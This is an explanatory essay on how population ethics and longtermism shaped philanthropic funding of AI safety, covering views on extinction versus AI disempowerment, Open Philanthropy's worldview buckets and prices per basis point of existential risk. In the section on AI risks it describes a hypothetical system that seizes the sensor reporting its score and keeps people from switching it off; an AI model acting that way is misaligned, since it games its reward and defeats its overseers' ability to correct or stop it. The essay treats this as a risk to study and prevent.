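Suppose that 10¹⁴ people will live if all goes well, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 60. If AI systems take over, the same number will live, but each with a lifetime wellbeing of 20. People alive now are halfway through their lives, so they would each lose 30 by dying early. The third disaster kills a billion people. The other 7 billion, and the 20 billion born during two centuries of rebuilding, live at a rate of 40 per lifetime instead of 60. Life then returns to normal. The table gives the losses in trillions of units, with a critical level of 30.

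| View | Extinction | Disempowerment with survivors | Disaster that kills a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0.5 |
| Critical-level | 3,000 | 4,000 | 0.5 |
| Wide person-affecting | 0.24 | 4,000 | 0.5 |
| Narrow person-affecting | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| Asymmetry, if good and bad simply add up | 0.24, minus the future misery it prevents | As on the wide or narrow view; worse if lives fall below zero | As on the wide or narrow view |
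| Suffering-focused | A gain if it ends more suffering than it causes | The worst if it multiplies suffering | Bad because of the pain and hardship |

The total view is the only one on which extinction is both the worst of the three outcomes and thousands of times as bad as the disaster that kills a billion (12,000 times, on these figures). On the narrow person-affecting view, the three rank in the same order, but extinction is only 2.4 times as bad as that disaster. On the critical-level view, disempowerment is worse than extinction, because lives that would have made the world better make it worse instead.

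On the wide person-affecting view, extinction is the least bad of the three. The disaster that kills a billion is twice as bad, because it leaves 20 billion people to live in a damaged world, while extinction leaves nobody. Many people will find this ranking as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion. A donor who accepted it would fund work to keep AI under human control, but would have little interest in bunkers that let a few thousand people restart civilization.

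A donor who is unsure which view is right could weight the loss on each view by her confidence in it. Greaves and Ord show that as the number of lives grows, this method increasingly favours the choices that are best on the total and critical-level views, even for someone who thinks those views are probably false. With only 1% confidence in the total view, the expected loss from extinction is still about 60 trillion units, or 120 times the loss from the disaster that kills a billion. But the method assumes that a unit of value is the same size on every theory, so the theory with the largest numbers tends to determine the result.

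For a donor who divides her confidence between the total view and the wide person-affecting view, extinction is worse than disempowerment only if she is more than two-thirds confident in the total view. That threshold depends on how bad life under AI rule would be. It would be lower if the survivors had a welfare level of 40 instead of 20.

### Valuing humanity without adding up lives

Some reasons to prevent extinction do not depend on how many people would otherwise live. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would lose motivation for much of what they do. For example, a scientist might see little point in starting a decades-long search for a cancer cure.

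If Scheffler is right, people alive now have a stake in humanity's survival even if none of them dies early, and a person-affecting view can count that stake. That stake explains why universal infertility would be dreadful for those who lived through it. But the loss depends on people seeing the end coming, so an AI that killed everyone without warning would not cause it.

Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself, and that the right response to a valuable thing that can last is to want it to last. People value a language or a species in this way, but they enjoy a concert and accept that it will end. Mogensen notes that this view fits the fact that most people want humanity to continue for a very long time but don't want the Earth to hold as many people as possible.

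Frick takes no position on how strong this reason is, so a funder can't use the argument to work out how much worse extinction is than a disaster that kills a billion people. A small colony of survivors might be enough to satisfy this reason. The implications for disempowerment are also unclear, because humans under AI rule might keep the capacities for thought, feeling and moral judgement that Frick values but have little freedom to use them.

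Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves this kind of concern. He cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Over the past 500 years, people have also driven other species to extinction at rates at least as high as those of the five great mass extinctions. Anyone who wants valuable things to last has reason to object to those extinctions too.

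In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that each generation can honour its debt to the past by passing on the language, crops, science and institutions it inherited from people it can never repay. On this view, a generation that let humanity die out would fail both its ancestors and its descendants. The argument makes carelessness about extinction seem wrong, but it does not show that preventing extinction should outweigh nearly everything else.

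### What one can justify to each person

Contractualists object to adding up lives. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is right if it is permitted by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and their complaints must be compared one at a time, so a hundred headaches can never outweigh one death.

Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, argues that this theory is largely incompatible with longtermism. She assumes, in longtermists' favor, that future people's complaints are as strong as those of the living. She also holds population size fixed and sets aside the non-identity problem.

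In her main example, each of 100 million people has a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove the risk. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. There is enough money to treat Arthur or the group, but not both. Treating the group would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but no member of it can complain of more than a 0.005% chance of death, while Arthur faces near-certain death. A contractualist who considers each person's prospects must treat Arthur.

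A contractualist might instead consider the outcome and object on behalf of the 5,000 people who will die, whoever they are. Curran replies that this works only when the risks are independent. A catastrophe such as a hostile AI affects everyone or no one. If the 0.005% is the chance that all 100 million die together, there is no outcome in which 5,000 die. Each of the 100 million then has a complaint of death discounted by 99.995%, and Arthur's complaint is still far stronger than any of these.

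Curran acknowledges that this reasoning could rule out policies that almost everyone supports. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city, and protecting them would use the money needed to save one dying patient elsewhere. It seems absurd to forbid a government from protecting the city. She answers that a government with many such projects can expect some of them to save lives, and that evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings reliably work when disaster comes, whereas nobody knows how to control the far future. But she concedes that this defence is incomplete. On the strict theory, it cannot justify a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives, and a useless project could qualify if it were grouped with useful ones.

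Curran's argument depends on how little a project changes each person's chances, so it also applies to people alive today. A programme that lowers the risk of extinction by one basis point improves each person's chance of survival by one in 10,000, which gives them a much weaker claim than Arthur's. A programme that halved a 10% risk would give each person a claim 500 times as strong as that.

### Whether most people find extinction uniquely bad

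Schubert and colleagues adapted Parfit's comparison for their experiments. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Those who chose the last two found extinction uniquely bad.

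The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave two of these versions to 196 Oxford students. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
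| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The sterility version comes closest to testing whether people who never exist count as a loss, because the catastrophe kills nobody. It doubled the share in Britain, but the rise in the United States fell just short of statistical significance. In the last version, participants read about a future without war, crime or depression. Their answers show that people care about losing a utopia, but are weaker evidence that people would care about losing a future that might turn out badly.

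Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. That is probably part of the explanation, since a short reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad in both countries. But even after the reminder, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans did not find it uniquely bad, and some of them may think that adding happy people is neutral. In a separate survey, 183 Americans rated how strongly they agreed that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint, and those who agreed more strongly were somewhat more likely to think extinction bad.

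The researchers also recruited 71 people from effective altruism circles who named existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the original question and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

Coleman and colleagues later surveyed people in the United States and China but did not repeat the comparison with near-extinction. In their three surveys, between 66% and 70% of respondents said it would be bad if humanity went extinct within about a century, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. In 2019, 78% of Americans surveyed had called extinction bad, but they had no neutral option. The reasons Coleman's American respondents endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

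## How the reasoning entered the largest funder's decisions

The staff who advised Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna knew these arguments well, and Nick Beckstead, one of the people who had made them, joined the staff. In 2014 the staff worked at GiveWell Labs, a project inside GiveWell that later became Open Philanthropy. That year they began to explain publicly how much weight they gave to people not yet born.

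### Future generations matter, but the choice of cause stays open

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it as chief executive before leaving in 2024. Karnofsky (2014), in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, accepted that most of the good a donor does may go to future generations. He based his argument more on history than on the number of stars humanity might settle. People who helped raise living standards over the past few centuries made a major difference to those alive today, and he expected improvements made now to benefit future people in the same way.

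This belief made him more interested in funding scientific research and work to reduce global catastrophic risks. He wrote that without it, he would probably have preferred to help the poor in developing countries, and would have been far more interested in animal welfare.

Karnofsky gave only limited weight to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. He could find no obvious flaw in its reasoning, but it relied on specific, largely speculative predictions about the distant future, and he thought it irrational to let such an argument dominate his decisions. Greaves and MacAskill later accounted for such doubt by lowering the expected number of future lives, which remained enormous. Karnofsky instead limited how much a speculative argument could influence him, regardless of the number it produced.

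Karnofsky also denied that accepting all of Bostrom's argument would settle which cause to fund. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential risk, so almost anything that makes people healthier, richer or more capable might reduce existential risk. Karnofsky thought that people who took clear opportunities to do good had a much better record of helping later generations than people who acted on theories about the distant future. The developers of the steam engine, for example, had no plan for later centuries. Concrete projects also teach donors what works. A donor who saw few reliable ways to make a huge difference to the far future might therefore do best to make a small, dependable improvement now, for instance by giving to GiveWell's charities.

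The historical record is weaker evidence about extinction than about progress in general, because past inventors could learn from their failures, and none of those failures could have killed everyone. Karnofsky himself allowed for exceptions. He thought people well placed to run projects that were unlikely to succeed but could bring very large benefits should run them, and he expected his own organization to take more such risks as it learned more. He already considered catastrophic risk a promising area, partly because few philanthropists worked on it, but he denied that anyone then knew enough to call it clearly the most important cause.

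### Why Beckstead made an exception for AI

A year later Beckstead considered which catastrophes the organization should try to prevent. He distinguished "level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from "level 2" events, which kill everyone. He associated the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, with an almost exclusive focus on level 2. In their view, humanity would eventually recover from anything less than extinction, so lesser disasters hardly affected its long-term prospects.

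Beckstead argued for a "dual focus" on both levels. He assumed, as his opponents did, that what matters overwhelmingly is whether civilization realizes its long-run potential. He argued that level 1 events, though survivable, threaten that potential too, so his case did not rely on the deaths they would cause. He thought a full recovery significantly more likely than not, but far from certain, because scholars disagree about what caused the progress of recent centuries and no modern disaster has been as severe.

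The argument then depends on multiplying two probabilities. Beckstead gave no figures, but suppose that over some period there is a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions, a 0.1% chance of one that kills everyone, and a 2% chance that civilization never recovers from the lesser pandemic. The risk to humanity's long-term potential from the lesser pandemic is

0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 0.2%,

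which is twice the risk from the pandemic that kills everyone. A funder who worked only on extinction would ignore two-thirds of the danger.

This works because the lesser pandemic is 100 times as likely as the greater one. Beckstead believed that survivable versions of nuclear war, climate change and almost every other risk he knew of were also much more likely. AI was the possible exception. He thought deliberate misuse of advanced AI was arguably more likely than extinction caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals, but he called this the most debatable of his examples and said the organization would write more about it.

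Suppose instead that AI has a 5% chance of causing a survivable disaster and a 5% chance of causing extinction. With the same 2% chance of never recovering, the survivable disaster carries a 0.1% risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential, a fiftieth of the risk from extinction. A funder could accept everything Beckstead wrote about pandemics and still spend nearly all its AI budget on preventing extinction and permanent loss of control.

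The exception became more important in 2016, when the organization made AI one of its main priorities. Beckstead had shown why longtermists should care about a pandemic that most people survive, but had left open whether they should care nearly as much about an AI disaster that most people survive. Misuse does not fit neatly into either of his levels. He described it as a level 1 event or perhaps a lasting change for the worse in civilization's course, which would include a permanent dictatorship built on AI.

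Beckstead mentioned other reasons for a dual focus but set them aside. It may be easier to win broad support for preventing the more likely disasters, and it may be easier to work out how society should respond to them. A funder might also doubt that long-term potential is the right thing to maximize. These reasons apply to AI whatever the odds of extinction, and the last would appeal to donors unsure about longtermism.

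### Which AI risks came first

In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority that year. The organization was committing more senior staff time to AI than to any other cause, and that time was scarcer than money. He applied the three tests the organization used for every cause: how important the problem is, how much others neglect it, and whether work on it can succeed.

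Karnofsky began the case for importance by estimating at least a 10% chance that people would develop "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole but named two kinds of danger that could become global catastrophes.

One risk Karnofsky considered was misuse, in which authoritarians or terrorists use AI to gain enormously powerful technologies. Another was accidents, in which a system pursues a goal its designers did not intend. For example, a program that learns by maximizing a score might take control of the sensor that reports the score, then keep people from switching the program off. Karnofsky did not think a globally catastrophic accident was likely, because he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes could make even a low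 probability very important.

He then turned to job losses and rising inequality as AI takes over people's work. He was "tentatively less likely" to focus on these, for three reasons:

- they would probably develop gradually, leaving time to respond;
- the damage would be less extreme, and less likely to amount to a global catastrophe as the organization defined it;
- other people neglected them somewhat less.

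Gradual onset is a reason to rank a harm below extinction, however many people may live in the future. If mass unemployment builds up over ten years, governments can change taxes and benefits along the way, but nobody can correct a mistake that has already killed everyone. This reasoning holds only if governments act in time. A present-focused donor who doubted that could reasonably fund work on unemployment early.

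How neglected a risk is also doesn't depend on future people, but on what others spend, which can change within a few years. In 2016 Karnofsky knew of no large private funder working on these risks apart from Elon Musk, who had paid for most of a three-year research programme and was shifting his focus to the newly founded OpenAI.

The reason about extreme damage is more complicated. Extinction is worse than unemployment on almost any view, but how much worse, and whether a small chance of it outweighs a large chance of unemployment, can depend on who counts. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of an accident that kills all 8 billion people, and a 20% chance that automation ruins the working lives of 500 million. The expected harms to people alive today are

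0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8 million deaths,

0.20 × 500,000,000 = 100 million ruined working lives.

A donor who counts only these people should put the accident first if a death is more than 12.5 times as bad as a ruined working life, which some would dispute. But if the accident would also prevent 10¹⁴ future lives (Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate), the expected loss rises to 100 billion lives, and the accident clearly comes first.

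The organization also took future people into account through its definition of a global catastrophe, which depended on long-term effects. Placing job losses below that threshold was therefore partly a judgement about the long run. Karnofsky gave no figure for future lives in his own discussion of importance. He compared the stakes of AI with those of the organization's work on American public policy, and judged the AI stakes high enough to outweigh the chance that transformative AI would not arrive within 20 years.

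The programme did include some nearer harms. Karnofsky wrote that AI surveillance, military robots and self-driving cars could matter a great deal even if AI never became transformative. But he thought most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI, and he suggested studying the misuse of surveillance and drones as a starting point for thinking about worse misuse later. He said any of this could easily change as the organization learned more.

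### Dividing the money into buckets

By January 2018 the organization had to decide how to divide a growing budget among causes that had little in common. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* explains the problem for a general audience. To compare AI safety with malaria or factory farming, a funder has to decide whether people not yet born matter as much as people alive today, and how much animals matter. If it acted only on its best guesses, it might give everything to one cause.

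Karnofsky's own views show how easily this could happen. In 2018 he still felt that it was far more important to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway than to make it more likely that many happy people come to exist. But he put the chance that he would eventually change his mind at well over 10%, and in that case he might come to think that preventing extinction was worth at least a trillion times as much as the lives it saves today. Even a 10% chance of that gives an expected multiplier of

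0.10 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 100 billion.

An ordinary expected-value calculation would therefore have committed nearly the whole fortune to an ethical view Karnofsky did not hold, and he did not want to follow the calculation that far. Greaves and Ord had described the same effect in their work on moral uncertainty.

The solution was to divide the money into worldview buckets and treat each as if it belonged to a different person with different values. The table shows the plan.

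| Bucket | What its grants should achieve | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Long-termist | Better prospects for the long-term future, mainly through a lower risk of global catastrophe | At least 50% |
| Near-termist, human-focused | Better lives for people over a shorter period | Not settled |
| Near-termist, animal-inclusive | The same, with significant weight on animals | "Substantial", but not settled |
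| Direct aid | Help for the poor that requires few assumptions | About 10% |

Good Ventures compared dividing its money among worldviews to friends buying lottery tickets together and agreeing to split the winnings. It reasoned that supporters of each worldview would have agreed to share the money if they had made a deal before knowing whose cause would attract a billionaire. The foundation also pointed out that additional spending on a single cause brings diminishing benefits, and that staff who know several causes can switch between them when they learn something new.

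Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the large long-termist share: there could be "an extremely large number of future humans" if humanity avoids catastrophe, and recent advances in powerful technologies had made this an unusually good time to reduce the risk. The first reason has little force on a person-affecting view, but someone who counts only living people could accept the second and might still want to fund a great deal of AI safety. Staff only expected to recommend the 50% figure, and Moskovitz and Tuna kept the final decision on how to divide the money.

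Each bucket also had its own standard for grants, replacing the organization's earlier single benchmark. Suppose a grantmaker is considering a $4 million grant for AI safety. At $4,000 per life, the same money spent on bednets would save 1,000 people. Under a single benchmark, the grantmaker would have to argue that the AI grant does more good than that. With separate buckets, the grantmaker only has to argue that it does more good, by long-termist standards, than the weakest grant the long-termist bucket would otherwise make.

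The funder still compares present and future people, but only when it decides how large each bucket should be. It then considers how plausible each worldview is, what division would be fair and which bucket has unusually good opportunities. It does not have to decide how many lives saved from malaria a given reduction in extinction risk is worth.

The buckets limit longtermism's influence on funding as well as protecting it. If the organization had scored every grant by Greaves and MacAskill's formula, AI safety would always have ranked above bednets. With buckets, half the budget or more could be allocated on longtermist grounds, but the organization could allocate the rest without considering them.

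Current harms from AI fit badly into this scheme. A longtermist grantmaker would value a project against biased lending software only for its effect on the distant future, which is probably small. A near-termist grantmaker would value it for the borrowers it helps, but would compare it with preventing malaria, and being wrongly refused a loan is far less serious than losing a child. The project would probably miss out on funding from both buckets without anyone comparing discrimination with extinction. The near-termist half of that result follows from the low cost of saving lives in poor countries, not from longtermism.

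Long-termist plans also affected how quickly other budgets grew. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky described a choice between expanding near-termist programmes and holding money back for long-termist work. Long-termist work was less ready to absorb the money, but he tentatively expected to recommend large sums for it. The organization decided to hold more in reserve for the time being. It also asked Beckstead to lead a team that would examine the debatable beliefs behind its choice of causes. Karnofsky gave as an example the forecast that there was a real chance of transformative AI by 2036.

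### Berger on the divide

In 2021 Alexander Berger, now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, became co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky. In its announcement, Open Philanthropy described Berger's causes as seeking "verifiable impact within our lifetimes" and Karnofsky's as aimed directly at the very long-run future. Berger's side also dropped the label "near-termist" and took the name Global Health and Wellbeing.

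In an interview that year, 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, Berger said the two sides disagreed more about how to reason under uncertainty than about values. The old label suggested that they disagreed about whether future people matter, but Berger was very sympathetic to the idea that most ethical value lies in the far future, and he thought person-affecting views had some crazy implications. He doubted that people could predict and influence the far future well enough to let it guide their choices. He preferred to weigh many rough considerations instead of multiplying through one long chain of assumptions, and he liked causes where donors could see what worked and do more of it.

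The head of the funder's near-term work could agree with Greaves and MacAskill about what extinction would destroy and still prefer bednets, because he was more confident that bednets would do what donors expected. He did not use the objection from population ethics.

Berger also explained how Open Philanthropy applied the long-termist standard. Its long-termist staff concentrated on AI, biological risks and building up the effective altruism movement. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the biosecurity team's main aim was to prevent pandemics ten or a hundred times worse. It gave lower priority to measures that would have helped against COVID but not against something far deadlier. Berger thought the scientific research team might have spent more than the biosecurity team on preparing for pandemics like COVID.

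Berger gave a reason why long-termists might focus even more on the worst cases after a disaster like COVID. Governments and other donors were now spending more on ordinary pandemic preparedness. If that spending also reduced the risk of extinction, the area had become less neglected, and a long-termist should look for measures that would help only in the worst pandemics. Berger thought this was the right conclusion for someone focused on the long-term future, but he worried that long-termists made their work sound more conventional than it was when they described it simply as pandemic preparedness.

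Berger said the long-termist team was spending well below its budget because it did not know where to put the money. The 50% allocation in the 2018 plan reflects the weight the organization gave to the long-term future, not the number of good projects it had found.

### From the long-term future to global catastrophic risks

Open Philanthropy later renamed the other half of its work too, calling the whole portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks." According to the organization, its Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) team became Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

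The published standard for grants no longer mentioned the distant future either. Open Philanthropy's *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios* says that staff tend to judge catastrophic-risk grants by how much they reduce the chance of an event "that endangers billions of people". They judge health and wellbeing grants by gains in wellbeing or in health, which can be measured in years of life, for example. The two portfolios still had separate standards, so a catastrophic-risk grant did not have to compete directly with grants for bednets.

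Under the 2018 standard, which counted the long-term future, a grantmaker could judge how much worse an AI takeover that kills everyone would be than a pandemic that kills 3 billion people. The new wording gives no basis for that comparison, since both events endanger billions. But the wording alone isn't enough to establish whether staff changed how they compared the two. A grantmaker who thought extinction a thousand times worse could apply both standards in the same way, and the organization kept trying to put a price on reductions in existential risk.

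Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* now uses an even broader definition, under which a risk counts if it threatens people around the world with "severe or even irreversible harm". Its example is a pandemic that collapses the world economy, from which humanity could recover. It gives the stakes, the small number of people in the field and the lack of money from other sources as reasons for funding the work, and does not mention future generations.

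Extinction has remained prominent for AI in particular. A call for proposals on AI governance, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, begins its list of extreme risks with the "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI". It describes these risks as plausible results of rapid progress in AI that scientists are still investigating and debating. Someone who gives moral weight only to people alive today could accept that reasoning.

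The health side of the organization now also funds work on some of AI's nearer-term effects. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call in which Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10 million to $30 million on ensuring that AI advances improve health and wellbeing, particularly for people in low- and middle-income countries. The money was for research, policy and field-building, not for new AI tools. Coefficient Giving is therefore willing to fund work on AI harms that do not threaten extinction, at least when they affect the health and wellbeing of the world's poor.

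### What Moskovitz and Tuna have said

Moskovitz and Tuna have said very little in public about whether unborn people matter. Good Ventures' explanation of the buckets is the closest thing to a statement from them, but its "we" covers both Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. The explanation treats the moral importance of unborn people as a question with no right answer.

Karnofsky reported in the same period that both of them strongly shared his feeling that a significant part of the money should go to straightforward help for the less fortunate, however promising the more speculative causes looked. This view is hard to reconcile with strong longtermism, unless the spending served some practical purpose, such as earning people's trust.

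In October 2025, Moskovitz explained his interest in AI safety in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*. When he and Tuna began giving, he dismissed effective altruists' worries about AI as science fiction. He assumed that developers would keep a dangerous system off the internet and turn it off if anything went wrong. Instead, he said, companies connected their systems to the internet immediately, and somebody built a program to destroy the world.

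He had also believed that language models could not do mathematics or improve much with scale. He later reviewed his predictions and found them wrong. By 2025 he thought very powerful AI might arrive soon, and he told Stratechery that "these problems are now". When asked whether one AI system would dominate or several would compete, he said he expected several, "if we survive". These are reasons for people alive today to be afraid, regardless of their views about later generations.

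Tuna's account is similar, though she came to the subject more slowly. She told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health and development. She was glad that colleagues worked on AI safety but did not fully feel their urgency. She said no single argument changed her mind. She watched evidence of progress in AI accumulate and trusted the colleagues who knew the subject best. She hopes that in the next five to ten years malaria and tuberculosis will be close to elimination worldwide, and that the world will manage transformative AI in a way that is "genuinely good for people".

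Their public statements don't support the claim that they fund AI safety because they believe most of what matters lies in the far future. But the statements also don't show that either of them rejects longtermism. The Stanford interviewer did not ask Tuna about future generations, and people speaking to a general audience often choose reasons that most listeners already accept.

The donors' own ethics may also explain less about the funding decisions than their staff's ethics do. Tuna said the belief she had revised most was about the importance of letting the people with the deepest understanding set the direction, even where it felt less intuitive to her. Moskovitz sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's grantmakers but had no time to pursue the argument while he was running Asana. For much of that time Karnofsky led the long-termist work, and he and Beckstead had both written at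 length about the value of future lives. By trusting these advisers, Tuna and Moskovitz could have funded longtermist priorities without deciding whether longtermism was true.

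## What funders would pay for a basis point of existential risk

Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff had their own standard, but they still needed a way to tell good grants from poor ones. Funders of health programmes can ask how much it costs to save a life. The nearest equivalent for existential risk is the cost of lowering it by one basis point. Since 2021, researchers and grantmakers have proposed figures ranging from under $2 million to more than $70 billion.

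Much of that spread arises because people were answering different questions. NunoSempere (2026) tries to separate these questions in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. He wrote the essay for SoGive, a British group that advises donors, a few years before posting it in July 2026.

### Value, maximum price and cost

Lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point saves 800,000 present lives in expectation. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, 800,000 lives are worth about $8 trillion.

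The most a donor should pay is far less, because the same money could save lives in other ways. If bednets save a life for $4,000, the cost of saving 800,000 people with nets is

800,000 × $4,000 = $3.2 billion.

A donor who counts only people alive now would save more lives by buying malaria nets than by paying more than $3.2 billion to reduce existential risk by one basis point.

Neither figure shows what the next grant will achieve. Suppose one project can remove a basis point for $50 million and another for $500 million. Both cost much less than $3.2 billion, but a funder with limited money should support the cheaper one first. NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones. A good pair is worth at least $6,000 to him because it improves his work and mental health, but he would not pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500. He suspects that confusion on this point has led people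 to overvalue longtermist projects. Work that costs $1 billion per basis point looks good compared with bednets, even though the $50 million project would achieve the same reduction for a twentieth of the price.

Counting future people raises the value of a basis point, and so the most a donor should pay for it, but it doesn't make any project more effective. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, one basis point saves 10 billion lives in expectation, 12,500 times as many as when only present people count. At $4,000 per life, a donor should be willing to pay $40 trillion, more than a third of what the world produces in a year. A project that costs $100 million per basis point saves a life for $125 if only present people count and for 1 cent if future people do too. A project that costs $50 million per basis point is twice as good on either view. Whether future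 people count therefore matters a great deal when a funder chooses between extinction risk and malaria, but hardly at all when it compares two projects that both reduce extinction risk.

### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

The best-known price comes from Ajeya Cotra, who was studying how Open Philanthropy should divide its money between worldviews. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in 2021, she said the organization had arrived at roughly $200 trillion per world saved. Nobody planned to spend that sum. Staff had estimated what fraction of a world a few billion dollars would save, and had scaled the cost up. A basis point is a ten-thousandth of a world, so it costs

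$200 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $20 billion.

The billions would have paid for research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Staff were already confident that they could spend the whole fortune usefully on near-termist causes, and they wanted to know whether long-termist causes could absorb that much too. They looked for work that could use a great deal of money and still do some fairly dependable good. They meant the estimate to be conservative and believed that work on AI did more good per dollar.

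The $20 billion is thus a rough estimate of what a basis point would cost when the last dollar in the bucket might be spent, after the better opportunities had run out. Open Philanthropy wanted each year's grants to do more good than that last dollar would. NunoSempere points out that someone could prefer buying a basis point for $20 billion to spending the same sum on global health and still expect to find much cheaper basis points elsewhere. A funder with a limited budget would have to find them. Effective altruist donors had perhaps $50 billion in 2021, and at Cotra's price all of it would have bought 2.5 of the 1,000 basis points of risk that Ord attributed to AI.

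At $20 billion, the comparison with nets also depends on whether future people are counted. Counting only people alive today, the money saves lives at $25,000 each, about six times what nets cost. Counting 10¹⁴ future people as well, it saves lives at $2 each. Far fewer future people would be enough to reverse the result. To match nets, the basis point has to save 5 million lives instead of 800,000, which requires 42 billion future people. At 10 billion lives per century, that is a little over four centuries. Someone who cared equally about everyone born before 2500 could therefore accept Cotra's last dollar without taking a view on whether people will settle space.

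### What would you pay for 0.01%?

In November 2021 Linch, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum how much they would pay for a one-basis-point (0.01%) cut in existential risk. The answer would affect which risks Rethink Priorities chose to study. A price per basis point and an estimate of each risk are enough to set a ceiling on spending for each cause, even without knowing which risks are easiest to reduce. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, so at $100 million per basis point, eliminating it would be worth only $1 million. His estimate for climate change is one in a thousand, which would make eliminating that risk worth $1 billion. For AI his estimate is one in ten, which gives $100 billion.

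Linch was comfortable funding projects at $100 million per basis point if the estimate of their effect was robust, and leaned towards funding urgent ones at $300 million. At $1 billion, Linch leaned against full funding but would pay for research and first steps, partly because more money might arrive later. Linch worked these numbers out from a project that people had recently come to think worth funding, though they had learned little new about it. Linch took its cost-effectiveness as a sign of the minimum funders would accept, then allowed for the possibility of having been too optimistic about the project and for the money donors might have in future.

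Other respondents used quite different methods. NunoSempere records that a forum member called Khorton arrived at $3.5 billion from the value of saving people alive today, and that his own answer, also based on present lives, was upwards of $70 billion. Another respondent started from a guess that grants by the Long-Term Future Fund did 10 to 100 times as much good as donations to global health. If a life costs $4,250 in global health, the guess implies a price between

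$4,250 × 800,000 ÷ 100 = $34 million

and ten times that. The respondent described this as a wrong method, since it takes for granted the very thing the question asks about.

*.01% Fund* (Linch, 2022), published the following year, proposed a fund that would give between $30,000 and $10 million to new projects. Each project had to be one that could, if all went well, reduce existential risk by a basis point at a total cost of $100 million to $1 billion. The fund never opened. In September 2022, Linch added a warning that the price range was off the cuff and probably too low, and that it might start an information cascade, in which people repeat one guess until it looks like agreement.

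Something like this did happen. Thomas Kwa tried to price everything in effective altruism in an unpublished document, and according to NunoSempere, he derived his prices from Linch's. SoGive began independently, with its own standard of £5,000 for a life saved. That came to £4 billion per basis point if only people now alive were counted, and as much as £2.5 × 10⁵⁵ if every being that might ever live was included. All the money in the world is perhaps £10¹⁴, so any project would qualify under the higher limit. SoGive instead tentatively adopted £750 million, the median of the forum's answers, and quoted Linch's warning alongside it.

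Longtermists in general share SoGive's difficulty. Once a donor counts the far future, cutting existential risk by a basis point is worth so much that its value doesn't rule out any price, so the donor has to set a price on grounds other than ethics.

### Prices set by the size of the budget

NunoSempere derives a price from how much money there is. Suppose that donors who care about existential risk have $9 billion, and that the total risk is 18%, or 1,800 basis points. If their money removed all of it, each basis point would have cost

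$9 billion ÷ 1,800 = $5 million.

He used ranges of $3 billion to $15 billion for the donors' money and 7% to 30% for the existential risk, and got an average of $5.4 million per basis point. A funder who can reduce the risk by a basis point at that price should do so eagerly, because at that rate the donors' combined money would be enough to eliminate the risk entirely.

His totals leave out the Anthropic founders' pledge. If $40 billion of that went to AI safety, the same division would give about $27 million per basis point, a fivefold increase with no change in the risk or in anyone's values.

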